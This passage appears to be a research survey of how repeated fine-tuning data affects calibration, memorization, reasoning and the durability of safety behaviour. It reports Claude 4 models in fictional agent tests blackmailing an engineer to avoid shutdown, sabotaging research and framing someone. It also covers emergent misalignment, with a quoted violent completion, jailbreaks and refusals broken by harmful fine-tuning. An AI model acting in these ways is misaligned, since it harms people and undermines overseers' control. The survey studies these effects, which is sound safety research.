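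The experiment varied the type of question but not the size of the dataset, so it doesn't measure the effect of repetition. It does suggest how repetition could cause overconfidence. A model that can't answer a question in the first epoch may answer it easily by the third. From then on, training on that question resembles training on known material, which raises confidence without improving accuracy. Nobody has tested whether material learned during fine-tuning behaves like material the model knew beforehand.

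Deleting known questions did not reliably improve calibration. Removing a quarter of them improved it on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Training only on new facts also carries a possible risk. Wang and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others, which found that fine-tuning a model on new knowledge can make it more likely to invent facts.

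### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Other parts of training can harm calibration even if no example is repeated. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) compared publicly available pretrained models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. On MMLU, the instruction-tuned versions were visibly more overconfident, although their developers had used different fine-tuning datasets.

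Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes a model's internal representations of different inputs less varied. They base this on a mathematical result that links less varied representations to larger errors in accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar data. The result depends on simplifying assumptions about how the data is distributed, so it offers a possible explanation but doesn't show that this happens in language models.

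Calibration also depends on which examples are used for fine-tuning. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on three different datasets, its ECE on MMLU was 11.3% with Alpaca, 5.0% with Tulu 3 and 3.8% with OpenHermes. They used the same basic recipe each time, though they tuned the learning rate. A study that compares two models fine-tuned for different numbers of epochs therefore needs to use the same examples for both, or the difference between datasets could easily exceed the effect of repetition.

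Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training strengthens those that score well, can also cause overconfidence. Suppose a model gets one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and "yes" is right 60% of the time. If the model says "yes" with probability q, its expected score is 0.4 + 0.2q, which is 0.52 when q matches the true 60% and 0.60 when the model always says "yes". Training on this score therefore pushes the model toward certainty, even when every question is new. Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report among the evidence of overconfidence after fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning included reinforcement learning. An overconfident chatbot is therefore weak evidence that its developer repeated data too often.

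### Label smoothing

Ordinary training gives the token that comes next a target probability of one and every other token a target of zero. Label smoothing takes a small share of the target, β, away from the correct token and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has K tokens, the correct token's target becomes 1 − β + β/K, and every other token's becomes β/K. With β at 0.1 and a large vocabulary, raising the correct token's probability above about 0.9 no longer lowers the loss.

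In the yes-or-no example, label smoothing would lead the model to a confidence of 0.95 instead of certainty. Its expected loss on new text would be 1.23 nats, compared with 1.85 for a model at 0.99 and 0.67 for one at the true probability of 0.6. Smoothing limits overconfidence, but it can't recover the true probability because the training data doesn't contain that information.

In practice, it works well. Each row of the table compares ordinary fine-tuning with label smoothing or one of three other methods, all on versions of Llama 3 8B.

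| Method | Test | Accuracy | ECE | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing on all examples | MMLU | 65.1% to 64.6% | 5.0% to 1.2% | Huang and colleagues |
| Label smoothing on known examples | OpenBookQA | 84.8% to 85.6% | 11.2% to 2.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Temperature scaling | OpenBookQA | 84.8% (no change) | 11.2% to 9.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| Ensemble of three models | OpenBookQA | 84.8% to 88.0% | 11.2% to 6.0% | Wang and colleagues |
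| Early model as an anchor | ARC-Challenge | 81.3% to 80.9% | 17.2% to 3.6% | Xie and colleagues |

Wang and colleagues smooth only the examples that the model already predicts well, and they update this selection as training proceeds. They found that smoothing unknown examples as well made the model less accurate on other tasks. If repetition turns unknown material into known material, their method should smooth more of the data in later epochs, when it is most needed. The comparisons in the table don't test this, because they don't vary the number of epochs.

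Huang and colleagues found that label smoothing helped the Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters less than the one with 8 billion. They argue that a small model with a large vocabulary has trouble concentrating its probability on one token, so it is less prone to overconfidence. Smoothing can only lower confidence, which doesn't help a model that is already too unsure. Smoothing also requires more memory, because the training program has to use the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary. For a batch of 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 256,000, a standard program needed 28 gigabytes for this step, but Huang and colleagues wrote one that needed 1.2.

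Better calibration doesn't necessarily mean less memorization. If a smoothed model gives every token of a stored passage a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding will still reproduce the passage in full.

### Stopping early and correcting afterward

Calibration is often best near the start of fine-tuning, so to protect it, a developer would have to measure ECE during training and stop when it starts to rise. The usual form of early stopping ends training only when performance on the task stops improving, and confidence may have been rising for some time by then. The models in the 216-combination comparison were all trained with early stopping, and many of their confidence scores still changed substantially. In the SciQ runs, returning to the better-calibrated early version would have lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points for Llama 3 and 1.4 for Qwen3.

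Xie and colleagues designed their method to avoid this trade-off. They freeze a copy of the early model and continue fine-tuning with a penalty for moving too far from its predictions. A second penalty keeps predictions in line with how the early model grouped similar examples. When they froze a later, more accurate model instead, ECE on ARC-Challenge was 9.7% rather than 3.6%, so the early model's uncertainty seems to account for much of the improvement.

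Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence without retraining it. Developers divide the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities, and choose the constant that gives the best calibration on a validation set. A constant above one lowers confidence without changing which answer ranks first. But the correction may not suit other kinds of questions. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on open-ended questions and chose the constant on similar ones. On OpenBookQA, the correction raised ECE from 12.7% to 40.7%.

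The training-based methods worked better on unfamiliar questions, but calibration errors remained large. The model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA with smoothing of known examples had an ECE of 14.8% on psychology questions, compared with 23.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a model on easy science questions and tested it on everyday common sense, their method reduced ECE from 25.4% to 12.5%. Developers who check calibration only on questions like those in the fine-tuning set will therefore underestimate the error users encounter on other kinds of questions.

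## Fine-tuning that improves while it memorizes

The strongest evidence for repeating data comes from teaching models to reason. Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model on chains of thought, which are step-by-step solutions, usually written by a stronger model and sometimes thousands of tokens long. Good examples are expensive to generate and check, so developers need to know whether to collect more or train longer on the ones they have. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) found that many passes over a few hundred examples gave much better test results than one pass over tens of thousands. The best models had memorized nearly all of their training text.

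### Fewer examples, same number of updates

Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models, Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on random samples from the Olmo 3 project's collection of reasoning examples, which cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and conversation. They updated the model after every example, so 51,200 updates could be one epoch on 51,200 unique examples, 16 epochs on 3,200, or 128 epochs on 400.

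Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher after fine-tuning for 128 epochs on 400 examples than after one epoch on 51,200. In pretraining, by contrast, fresh data usually works better than repeated data. If anything, the setup favored the single epoch, because Kopiczko and colleagues had chosen the learning rate that worked best for it.

They used three tests: the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and GPQA, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table shows average accuracy across the three. The figures in brackets are token accuracy, the percentage of tokens in the training responses that match the model's top prediction given the correct preceding text.

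| Epochs | Unique examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 (75.7) | 15.0 (76.6) | 8.4 (76.6) |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 (84.1) | 25.4 (84.2) | 21.8 (88.5) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 (92.2) | 33.4 (91.6) | 29.1 (96.1) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 (98.0) | 37.6 (97.7) | 25.7 (99.9) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 (100) | 36.2 (100) | 22.9 (100) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 (100) | 30.4 (100) | 12.4 (100) |

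Most of the improvement came in the first 8 or 16 epochs. Olmo3-7B then held steady, but Qwen3-8B fell from 37.6% at 16 epochs to 30.4% at 128, and Qwen3-4B fell from 29.1% at 8 epochs to 12.4%. Runs with more epochs used fewer unique examples, so the decline could come from too many repeats or too few examples. Qwen3-4B also trained with a learning rate 50% higher than the other two models, which may be one reason it memorized its data and declined sooner. Differences of a point or two mean little, because the AIME tests are short and each result comes from a single training run.

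More unique examples still helped when the number of epochs stayed the same. In a separate experiment, Olmo3-7B trained for 16 epochs on mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B averaged 26.1% with 400 examples and 35.5% with 1,600, though the second run was also four times as long. With solutions from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the extra examples and training made almost no difference (20.6% and 20.8%).

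### Learning to finish

After one epoch, only 24% of Olmo3-7B's outputs finished. The rest hit the 30,000-token limit, usually without giving an answer. After 32 epochs, 89% finished. Kopiczko and colleagues give a breakdown for GPQA, based on four attempts at each question.

| Epochs | Unique examples | Outputs that finished | Correct among finished | Correct among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
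| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.6% | 40.0% |

The one-epoch model scored about half of what random guessing would on four-option questions because it so often failed to answer. Accuracy among finished outputs hardly changed, so the higher finishing rate accounts for the entire gain. If the one-epoch model had finished 98.6% of its outputs and kept its 43.0% accuracy, it would have scored 42.4%, slightly more than the 16-epoch model.

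This calculation may overstate how much of the gain comes from finishing. The one-epoch model probably finished more often on easy questions, while the 16-epoch model was nearly as accurate across almost all the questions, so its reasoning could have improved too. A fairer test would cut off the one-epoch model's reasoning and make it choose an answer. The breakdown also covers only GPQA, and finishing may explain less of the gain on AIME.

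Olmo3-7B learned to end its responses far more reliably from 3,200 examples seen 16 times each than from 51,200 seen once. The reason is not obvious, because every update used one complete response, so each model in the comparison trained on 51,200 endings, counting repeats. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure helps a model learn the convention of concluding a long solution, but they leave the underlying cause as an open problem.

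### Higher accuracy despite overfitting

These models were overfitting by the usual definition. As the number of epochs grew, Olmo3-7B's training loss approached zero and its held-out loss rose substantially, while its test scores improved or held steady. Held-out loss can rise without lowering test scores because it depends on the exact wording of a solution. If a model is almost certain that the next word is "so" and the text has "therefore", its loss on that word is high, but it can still reach the right answer.

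Fine-tuned models with worse held-out loss were better at the task, so held-out loss didn't reflect their ability, just as it didn't reveal memorization in the pretraining experiments. These models also became more confident in predictions that differed from the held-out text, so their calibration may have worsened even as their accuracy rose.

Since held-out loss is a poor guide here, Kopiczko and colleagues propose token accuracy as a stopping rule, where a developer adds epochs until the model predicts nearly all of its training tokens. Each model in the table scored at or near its best when token accuracy was between 96% and 98%. Waiting for 100% would have been a mistake with Qwen3-4B, which had already lost 3.4 points at 99.9%.

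A developer who follows this rule will also keep training until much of the training set is extractable. A model with perfect token accuracy will recite an entire training response under greedy decoding, because each correct token leads to the next. At 98% accuracy, about 36% of 50-token stretches would contain no errors if errors fell at random. Real errors probably cluster where the text is less predictable, which would leave more stretches intact. Recitation matters little for public mathematics solutions, but it would be a serious leak if the examples were private records.

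Using fewer examples does help privacy in one way, because a developer can read 400 examples and remove anything personal, which is much harder with 51,200. The fine-tuning then poses no risk to people whose records were left out, but it poses a much greater risk to anyone whose records remain.

Nobody knows whether the models had to memorize the examples to improve. Repeating the experiment with Goldfish loss, which leaves the same tokens out of the loss in every epoch, could test this. If the models still learned to reason and finish without being able to recite the examples, memorization would be an avoidable side effect.

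### What models learn from wrong solutions

Kopiczko and colleagues also split Qwen3-8B's math solutions into those with correct final answers and those with incorrect ones, then trained Olmo3-7B on each group separately. After 16 epochs on 400 examples, the two groups produced similar results.

| Test | Trained on right solutions | Trained on wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 23.4% | 29.3% |
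| AIME 2024 | 37.3% | 40.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 34.2% | 33.3% |

Since the model can't have learned correct answers from the wrong solutions, it probably improved by learning to work through a problem at length and then commit to an answer, using mathematics it already knew from pretraining. The researchers similarly suggest that repetition in general may bring out existing abilities without adding new ones.

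However, a solution with a wrong final answer may still contain many sound steps, since a single slip near the end is enough to make the answer wrong. Kopiczko and colleagues also point out that the incorrect solutions probably come from harder problems, which may be more useful for training. The correct and incorrect solutions therefore probably differ in difficulty too, so the experiment doesn't show that errors are harmless.

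### Replication and its limits

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, obtained a similar result with a larger model, Qwen3-14B. They trained it on mathematics solutions for 640 updates in every run. On eight of nine tests, including tests of coding and science, the model scored higher after eight epochs on about 2,500 examples than after one epoch on 20,000. On AIME 2024, it scored 61.7% with repetition and 48.0% without. The exception was HaluEval, a test of truthfulness, on which it scored 72.6% with repetition and 75.2% without.

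A third run made eight passes over all 20,000 examples and scored 66.0% on AIME 2024. It used larger batches to stay within 640 updates, so it processed eight times as many examples as either of the other two. Repetition was the better use of a limited amount of training, but with more training, combining repetition with more unique examples worked better.

Changes in the length of the model's answers are further evidence that finishing the training run matters. In Ren and colleagues' eight-epoch runs, answers first grew much longer, often when scores were at their lowest, then shortened as scores recovered. Early versions of the model kept exploring unproductive approaches. Someone who tested only those versions would conclude that fine-tuning had done little good.

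Ren and colleagues also looked for when further training became harmful. With a learning rate that declined over the run, 16 epochs caused no general deterioration. With a constant learning rate, scores on some tests outside mathematics fell late in training. When they doubled that constant rate, scores fell on most tests, including mathematics, and answers grew longer again. The number of epochs a model can be trained for without harm therefore depends on the learning rate, so Kopiczko and colleagues' figures may not apply to other training settings.

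Repetition can also do harm when the examples leave out steps. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models on chains of simple arithmetic operations and tested them on longer chains. In one format, each written step combined two operations and showed both. Training on 6,000 such examples for 64 epochs gave better results than training for one. In another format, each step showed only the second operation, so the model had to work out the first without writing it down. With this format, 64 epochs gave worse results than one. The researchers suspect that the models memorized these examples or became too specialized to the chain lengths they had trained on.

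Researchers also disagree somewhat about how much unique data reasoning requires. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that the quality and structure of the examples matter more than their number. But *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on larger sets used rare solution methods more often and solved more questions with them. A set of 400 examples can contain only a few rare methods, and repeating the set doesn't add any.

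### From sixteen epochs to two

Developers were fine-tuning for many epochs before anyone ran these comparisons. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They fine-tuned it for 16 epochs because further epochs improved human ratings of its answers, even though validation loss began to rise after the first.

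The number of epochs has varied since then. Kopiczko and colleagues report that Olmo 3 was trained for two epochs on more than 2 million examples, DeepSeek-R1 for two or three, and LIMO for 15 on a small, carefully selected set. They note that developers typically report these numbers as part of a training recipe, without testing alternatives.

Fine-tuning for facts can stop improving accuracy much sooner. In *MEMO*, Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to store the contents of a document collection so that another model could query them. They trained for three epochs, and most models were most accurate after the second. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, because their generated questions and answers overlap heavily.

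The epoch count greatly understates the repetition here. One of the three datasets contained 664,762 question-and-answer pairs generated from 5,296 short documents, or about 125 pairs per document. After two epochs, a model had trained on material from each document around 250 times, in different wordings, so the early peak isn't evidence that facts need only two exposures. It also doesn't contradict the results for reasoning, where the aim is to learn a procedure that works on new problems.

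### Safety effects

Kopiczko and colleagues checked whether repetition made Olmo3-7B forget what it already knew. Its scores on the MMLU knowledge test fell below the pretrained baseline both when it trained repeatedly on 200 examples and when it trained once on larger sets, but repetition caused less forgetting for the same number of updates. MMLU scoring compares the probabilities of the answer choices, so it doesn't depend on whether the model finishes its responses. However, MMLU measures only knowledge, and the model came straight from pretraining, so it had few trained-in behaviors to lose.

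They did not measure calibration or refusals, or test whether an attacker could identify or extract training examples. Token accuracy shows that the models had memorized their training text, but not how easily someone without that text could recover it. Quek and colleagues and Matsutani and colleagues studied accuracy and did not measure these outcomes either.

Repetition may reduce one side effect. A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up that model's preferences, even if the text never mentions them. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found that training on 1,000 examples for 16 epochs, instead of 16,000 examples for one, cut the transfer of a favorite animal from 34% to 2%, with no loss in mathematics performance. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) similarly reports that training on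 a small dataset for up to 40 epochs did not pass on such a preference as effectively as training on more unique data. Prasanna and colleagues are unsure whether the same would hold for harmful traits.

Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning on long reasoning weakened refusals, but they did not compare how repeated and fresh examples affected refusals.

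## Whether trained-in behaviors stay broad and durable

Developers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests can't write an example of every such request, and they often don't control what happens to the model afterward. The refusals therefore need to be broad, meaning they also appear in situations unlike the training examples, and durable, meaning they survive later training.

A trained-in behavior can be broad but not durable, or the reverse. A model might refuse every kind of dangerous request when it is released, then stop refusing after a customer fine-tunes it on something harmless. Another might keep refusing through any amount of later training, but only when requests are worded like its training examples. Lack of durability is a familiar problem. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples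 broke a model's refusals.

### How repetition could affect each property

Training on repeated data could make a behavior narrower. If a developer trains a model repeatedly on 500 dangerous requests, each paired with a refusal, the model can learn to predict the refusals either by learning what makes a request dangerous or by memorizing the wording of the requests. Either way, once it predicts every refusal with near certainty, the loss is close to zero and further epochs change little. With fresh examples, a model that had only memorized wording would keep making errors, and each error would push it toward the general rule.

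It could also make the behavior more durable. For a choice between refusing and complying, ordinary training pushes with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusing. The push acts on the log-odds, s = ln(p/(1 − p)). If the model starts at even odds and each exposure counts as one unit of training, then after n exposures

s + e<sup>s</sup> = n + 1

The table gives the chance that the model refuses the request right after this training, and again after later training on other material has lowered the log-odds by 3. The formula and the figure of 3 are simplifications for illustration.

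| Exposures | Refuses at first | Refuses after later training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 7% |
| 4 | 79% | 16% |
| 16 | 93% | 42% |
| 64 | 98% | 75% |

Going from 16 exposures to 64 hardly changes the model's behavior at first but makes a large difference later. A developer who tests refusals only before release would miss most of the benefit. However, these figures describe a request from the training set. If the model has memorized that request's wording, the extra exposures may do little for a new request.

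Developers can also repeat a behavior without repeating any example, by writing thousands of different examples of it. In principle, this strengthens the behavior without rewarding the model for memorizing any particular wording. Most research on breadth and durability concerns this kind of repetition, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem about the effects of training for multiple epochs on the same examples.

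### Training on cases that resemble the test

The good behavior that Anthropic's Claude 4 models learned from safety training on chats did not extend reliably to their work as agents. In fictional scenarios where they read email and used software tools, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the story called the AI something other than Claude.

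To reduce misbehavior, the researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test, kept responses in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then tried other training data. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
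|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the responses | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same type | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on examples of the right action alone had little effect, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for the action made a large difference. To get responses that included reasons, Kutasov and colleagues instructed the model to think carefully about ethics and transparency, then removed those instructions before training on its answers. Some comparisons gave similar results when every dataset had 8,000 conversations, so the number of examples doesn't explain the pattern.

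The advice data, in which a user asks for help with a difficult situation and the model discusses it without acting or using tools, was the least like the test. It matched the best test-like set with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens and produced the best overall score on a broader automated behavioral audit. Training on test-like dilemmas improved the test score but did not reduce misbehavior on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. Yet in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas. Training on cases like the test can therefore make the test useless for detecting misbehavior that remains in other situations.

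Careful writing also mattered. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude revised each response using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

#### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs behaving well. With a large, well-constructed set, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the constitution doesn't discuss the test scenarios. The rate was still falling when the set reached about 350 million tokens.

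A model might recite the constitution without acting on it. Across the experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and resorted to blackmail less, which is evidence that they weren't only reciting it. But training on more documents could have improved each of the three measures for a separate reason. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap, so some of what these models learned was apparently knowledge about a character called Claude that did not fully determine their own answers.

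The improvements lasted through further training. The researchers prepared several versions of a smaller model, some with the constitution documents and some without, then gave them all reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behavior. The versions that started with the documents stayed ahead. Variety also helped at this stage. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary chat exercises made the agent scores improve faster, even though the exercises never required the tools.

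These experiments show that different kinds of examples can broaden a behavior more than a larger number of similar ones. The researchers varied the content and size of the datasets but not the number of epochs, so the results don't show what happens when a model sees the same examples again. Repeating a narrow set can't add the missing variety, but whether it would make the behavior narrower is untested here.

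### Fifteen epochs on 500 safety examples

A small training set can work well if its examples are varied. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. In each training example, the model summarizes the answer it would give, checks that summary against a safety policy, and then answers or declines. Writing out the answer is meant to make a disguised request easier to recognize as harmful.

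Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for two epochs on the full dataset of 80,426 examples. The dataset includes plain and disguised harmful requests, along with harmless requests that resemble each type, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything unusual. The trained-in behavior was fairly broad. According to one automated judge, the share of safe responses, averaged over plain requests and seven kinds of attack, rose from 31% to 90%, and on TAP, an attack that contributed nothing to the training data, it rose from 17% to 86%.

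They then trained the same model on random samples of 100 to 5,000 examples for 15 epochs each. With 500 examples, the model did about as well as with the full dataset. It processed 7,500 examples, counting repeats, compared with about 161,000 in the full run. Repeating a small set 15 times evidently didn't prevent the model from learning a useful defense.

The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about repetition. First, the numbers of examples and epochs, the batch size and the total amount of training all changed together. Two epochs on 500 examples might have worked just as well, or one epoch on 7,500 different examples might have worked better. Second, the tests of the small sets covered only plain requests and three attacks. Two of those attacks used methods that had also supplied about a fifth of the training data, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 100 such examples.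 The small-set tests left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. On one of these, even the model trained on the full dataset gave unsafe responses 28% of the time.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's because each of the 500 examples explains why a response is or isn't safe, and the sample mixes several kinds of requests. The procedure may also be easy to learn because it draws on knowledge the model already has about harmful content, much as repeated reasoning examples seem to bring out mathematics learned in pretraining. Cao and colleagues did not test that explanation or whether the defense survives later fine-tuning.

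### When unwanted behavior spreads

Training sometimes produces a broader behavior than anyone intended. In 2025, Betley and others reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on computer code with hidden security flaws, gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, including some that expressed a wish to control or harm people. The training data contained no mention of such things. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

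Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and looked for it in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, usually with two random seeds. They had the models complete 240 sentences, three times each, and used another model to score the answers from 0 to 10. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code described ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and killing them.

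Comparing the two copies separates the effect of insecure code from the effect of fine-tuning in general, which can also weaken good behavior. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, while three other models did so with one seed. Larger models were affected more, though that trend depends heavily on the few models above 200 billion parameters.

#### Stopping before the end of the epoch

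Schreiber and Goldstein saved the models at intervals during training. For each of the seven affected runs, they found the latest saved version that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. In five of the seven, that version had already learned at least 90% of the insecure coding task. The other two had learned 87% and 75%.

At the eighth update, after 1,024 training examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task in one run and all of it in the other, without a significant increase in misalignment. Misalignment appeared later, as training continued to the end of the epoch.

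All this happened in a single epoch over 5,400 examples, so the result concerns training that continues after a model has learned the task, not repeated data. Extra epochs would also continue training past that point and might have the same effect, but so might another 10,000 new examples of insecure code.

Early stopping is also less reliable than it appears from the count of five in seven. A difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real. With one seed, the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 1.34 points worse after training on insecure code, but this counted as no misalignment because the scores varied so much. Qwen3-235B counted as misaligned with a smaller difference of 1.02. When the researchers used prompts designed to draw out bad behavior, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained version.

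Stopping early worked much worse when the training data was closer to the behavior being tested. Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all of them became misaligned on the sentence test before learning 90% of the task. This is less surprising than the result for code, because several of the test sentences concern human safety, which a model learns to disregard when it learns to give reckless medical advice.

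When a developer can't save intermediate versions of a model, a lower learning rate may reduce misalignment. OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the finished GPT-4o model, so the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance. In this and other fine-tuning experiments, the learning rate mattered as well as the amount of data.

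#### Misalignment and training loss

Early stopping may not let a model learn a task without the side effects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters on several narrow datasets, including insecure code and risky financial advice. In most cases, misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the financial advice with many different learning rate schedules, hoping to find one that gave a low training loss without the misalignment. They compared every pair of runs, and on their largest test sets, the run with the lower loss scored at most about four points out of 100 higher on alignment. Changing the schedule did not let the model learn the data well and stay aligned.

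The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Early stopping also failed on the medical data, which resembles the financial advice. The studies also measured progress differently. A model can reach its final score for writing insecure code while its training loss is still falling, because the loss also depends on the exact wording of every answer. Misalignment could therefore appear after the task is learned and still track the training loss. If so, adding epochs to drive the loss toward zero would worsen the misalignment, but Zhang and colleagues did not vary the number of epochs separately.

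#### Doubts about the effect itself

The size of emergent misalignment depends on how researchers measure it. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and others chose their eight featured questions after seeing the results. The misalignment rate was about 20% on those questions, compared with 6% on the 48 questions chosen in advance. The problem also doesn't show up clearly in ordinary refusal tests. In the new GPT-4o experiment, the model trained on insecure code still refused 98% of harmful requests, compared with 99% for the one trained on secure code.

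Harmful content may not be the only cause of misalignment. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most popular ones, but both caused some.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, showed how a superficial feature of the data can make a trained-in behavior look durable. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice about the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned, and about 40 safe examples reversed most of the misalignment. The second round of risky advice then had almost no effect, so the model seemed to have become resistant.

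But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made them similar in length, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. The apparent resistance had depended on answer length, and they conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is weaker than earlier work suggested. They did reproduce the basic effect, though, and report results for only one model. Other experiments on durability could have the same problem. In a future experiment on repetition, for example, a difference in length or style between the repeated and fresh examples could produce the result.

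### Longer pretraining and later fine-tuning

Durability also depends on the base model. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that more pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning, even though it makes the base model better. The paper calls this catastrophic overtraining.

Springer and colleagues took public versions of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a science benchmark. On average, it was no better than a version with half as much pretraining. Because these versions come from a single run in which the learning rate changed over time, the researchers also trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters separately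 for 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with a full learning rate schedule, and found the same problem.

Their explanation is that a model's parameters become more sensitive to change as pretraining continues. When they added the same amount of random noise to each model, those with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

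#### A simple model of sensitivity

Springer and colleagues analyzed a simple two-layer linear network that learns patterns one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ<sup>2</sup>. But the pattern can now be damaged too. If random noise of size γ is added to the parameters of a network of width d, having learned the pattern changes the loss after the noise by about

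2dγ<sup>2</sup>σ − σ<sup>2</sup>

The first term is the extra damage and the second is the benefit. Suppose 2dγ<sup>2</sup> is 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 2 adds 1 to the final loss and removes 4, lowering it by 3. Learning a weak pattern of strength 0.3 adds 0.15 and removes only 0.09, raising the loss by 0.06. Later pretraining adds mostly weak patterns, and beyond some point the added sensitivity raises the loss more than the patterns reduce it. That point comes later when there is less noise.

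Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate reduces the damage for the same reason, but it can also leave the model worse at the new task. In the small models, choosing the best learning rate for each task delayed or prevented the problem only in some cases.

#### What this means for safety training

The longest of the small runs used 128 billion tokens of C4, less than the dataset contains, so longer training can produce the effect without repeated data. Extra epochs might have the same effect, but these experiments don't compare repeated and fresh tokens.

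Model size also matters. Springer and colleagues did not see the problem in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B trained on the same number of tokens has a ratio of roughly 3,000. The problem could appear in larger models with more training, but these results don't show how much more.

They also measured knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, but not refusals or other safety behaviors. If greater sensitivity extends to those behaviors, a heavily pretrained model might lose them more easily when a customer fine-tunes it, but it might also learn them more easily in the first place. Both possibilities are still untested.

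### Putting alignment material into pretraining

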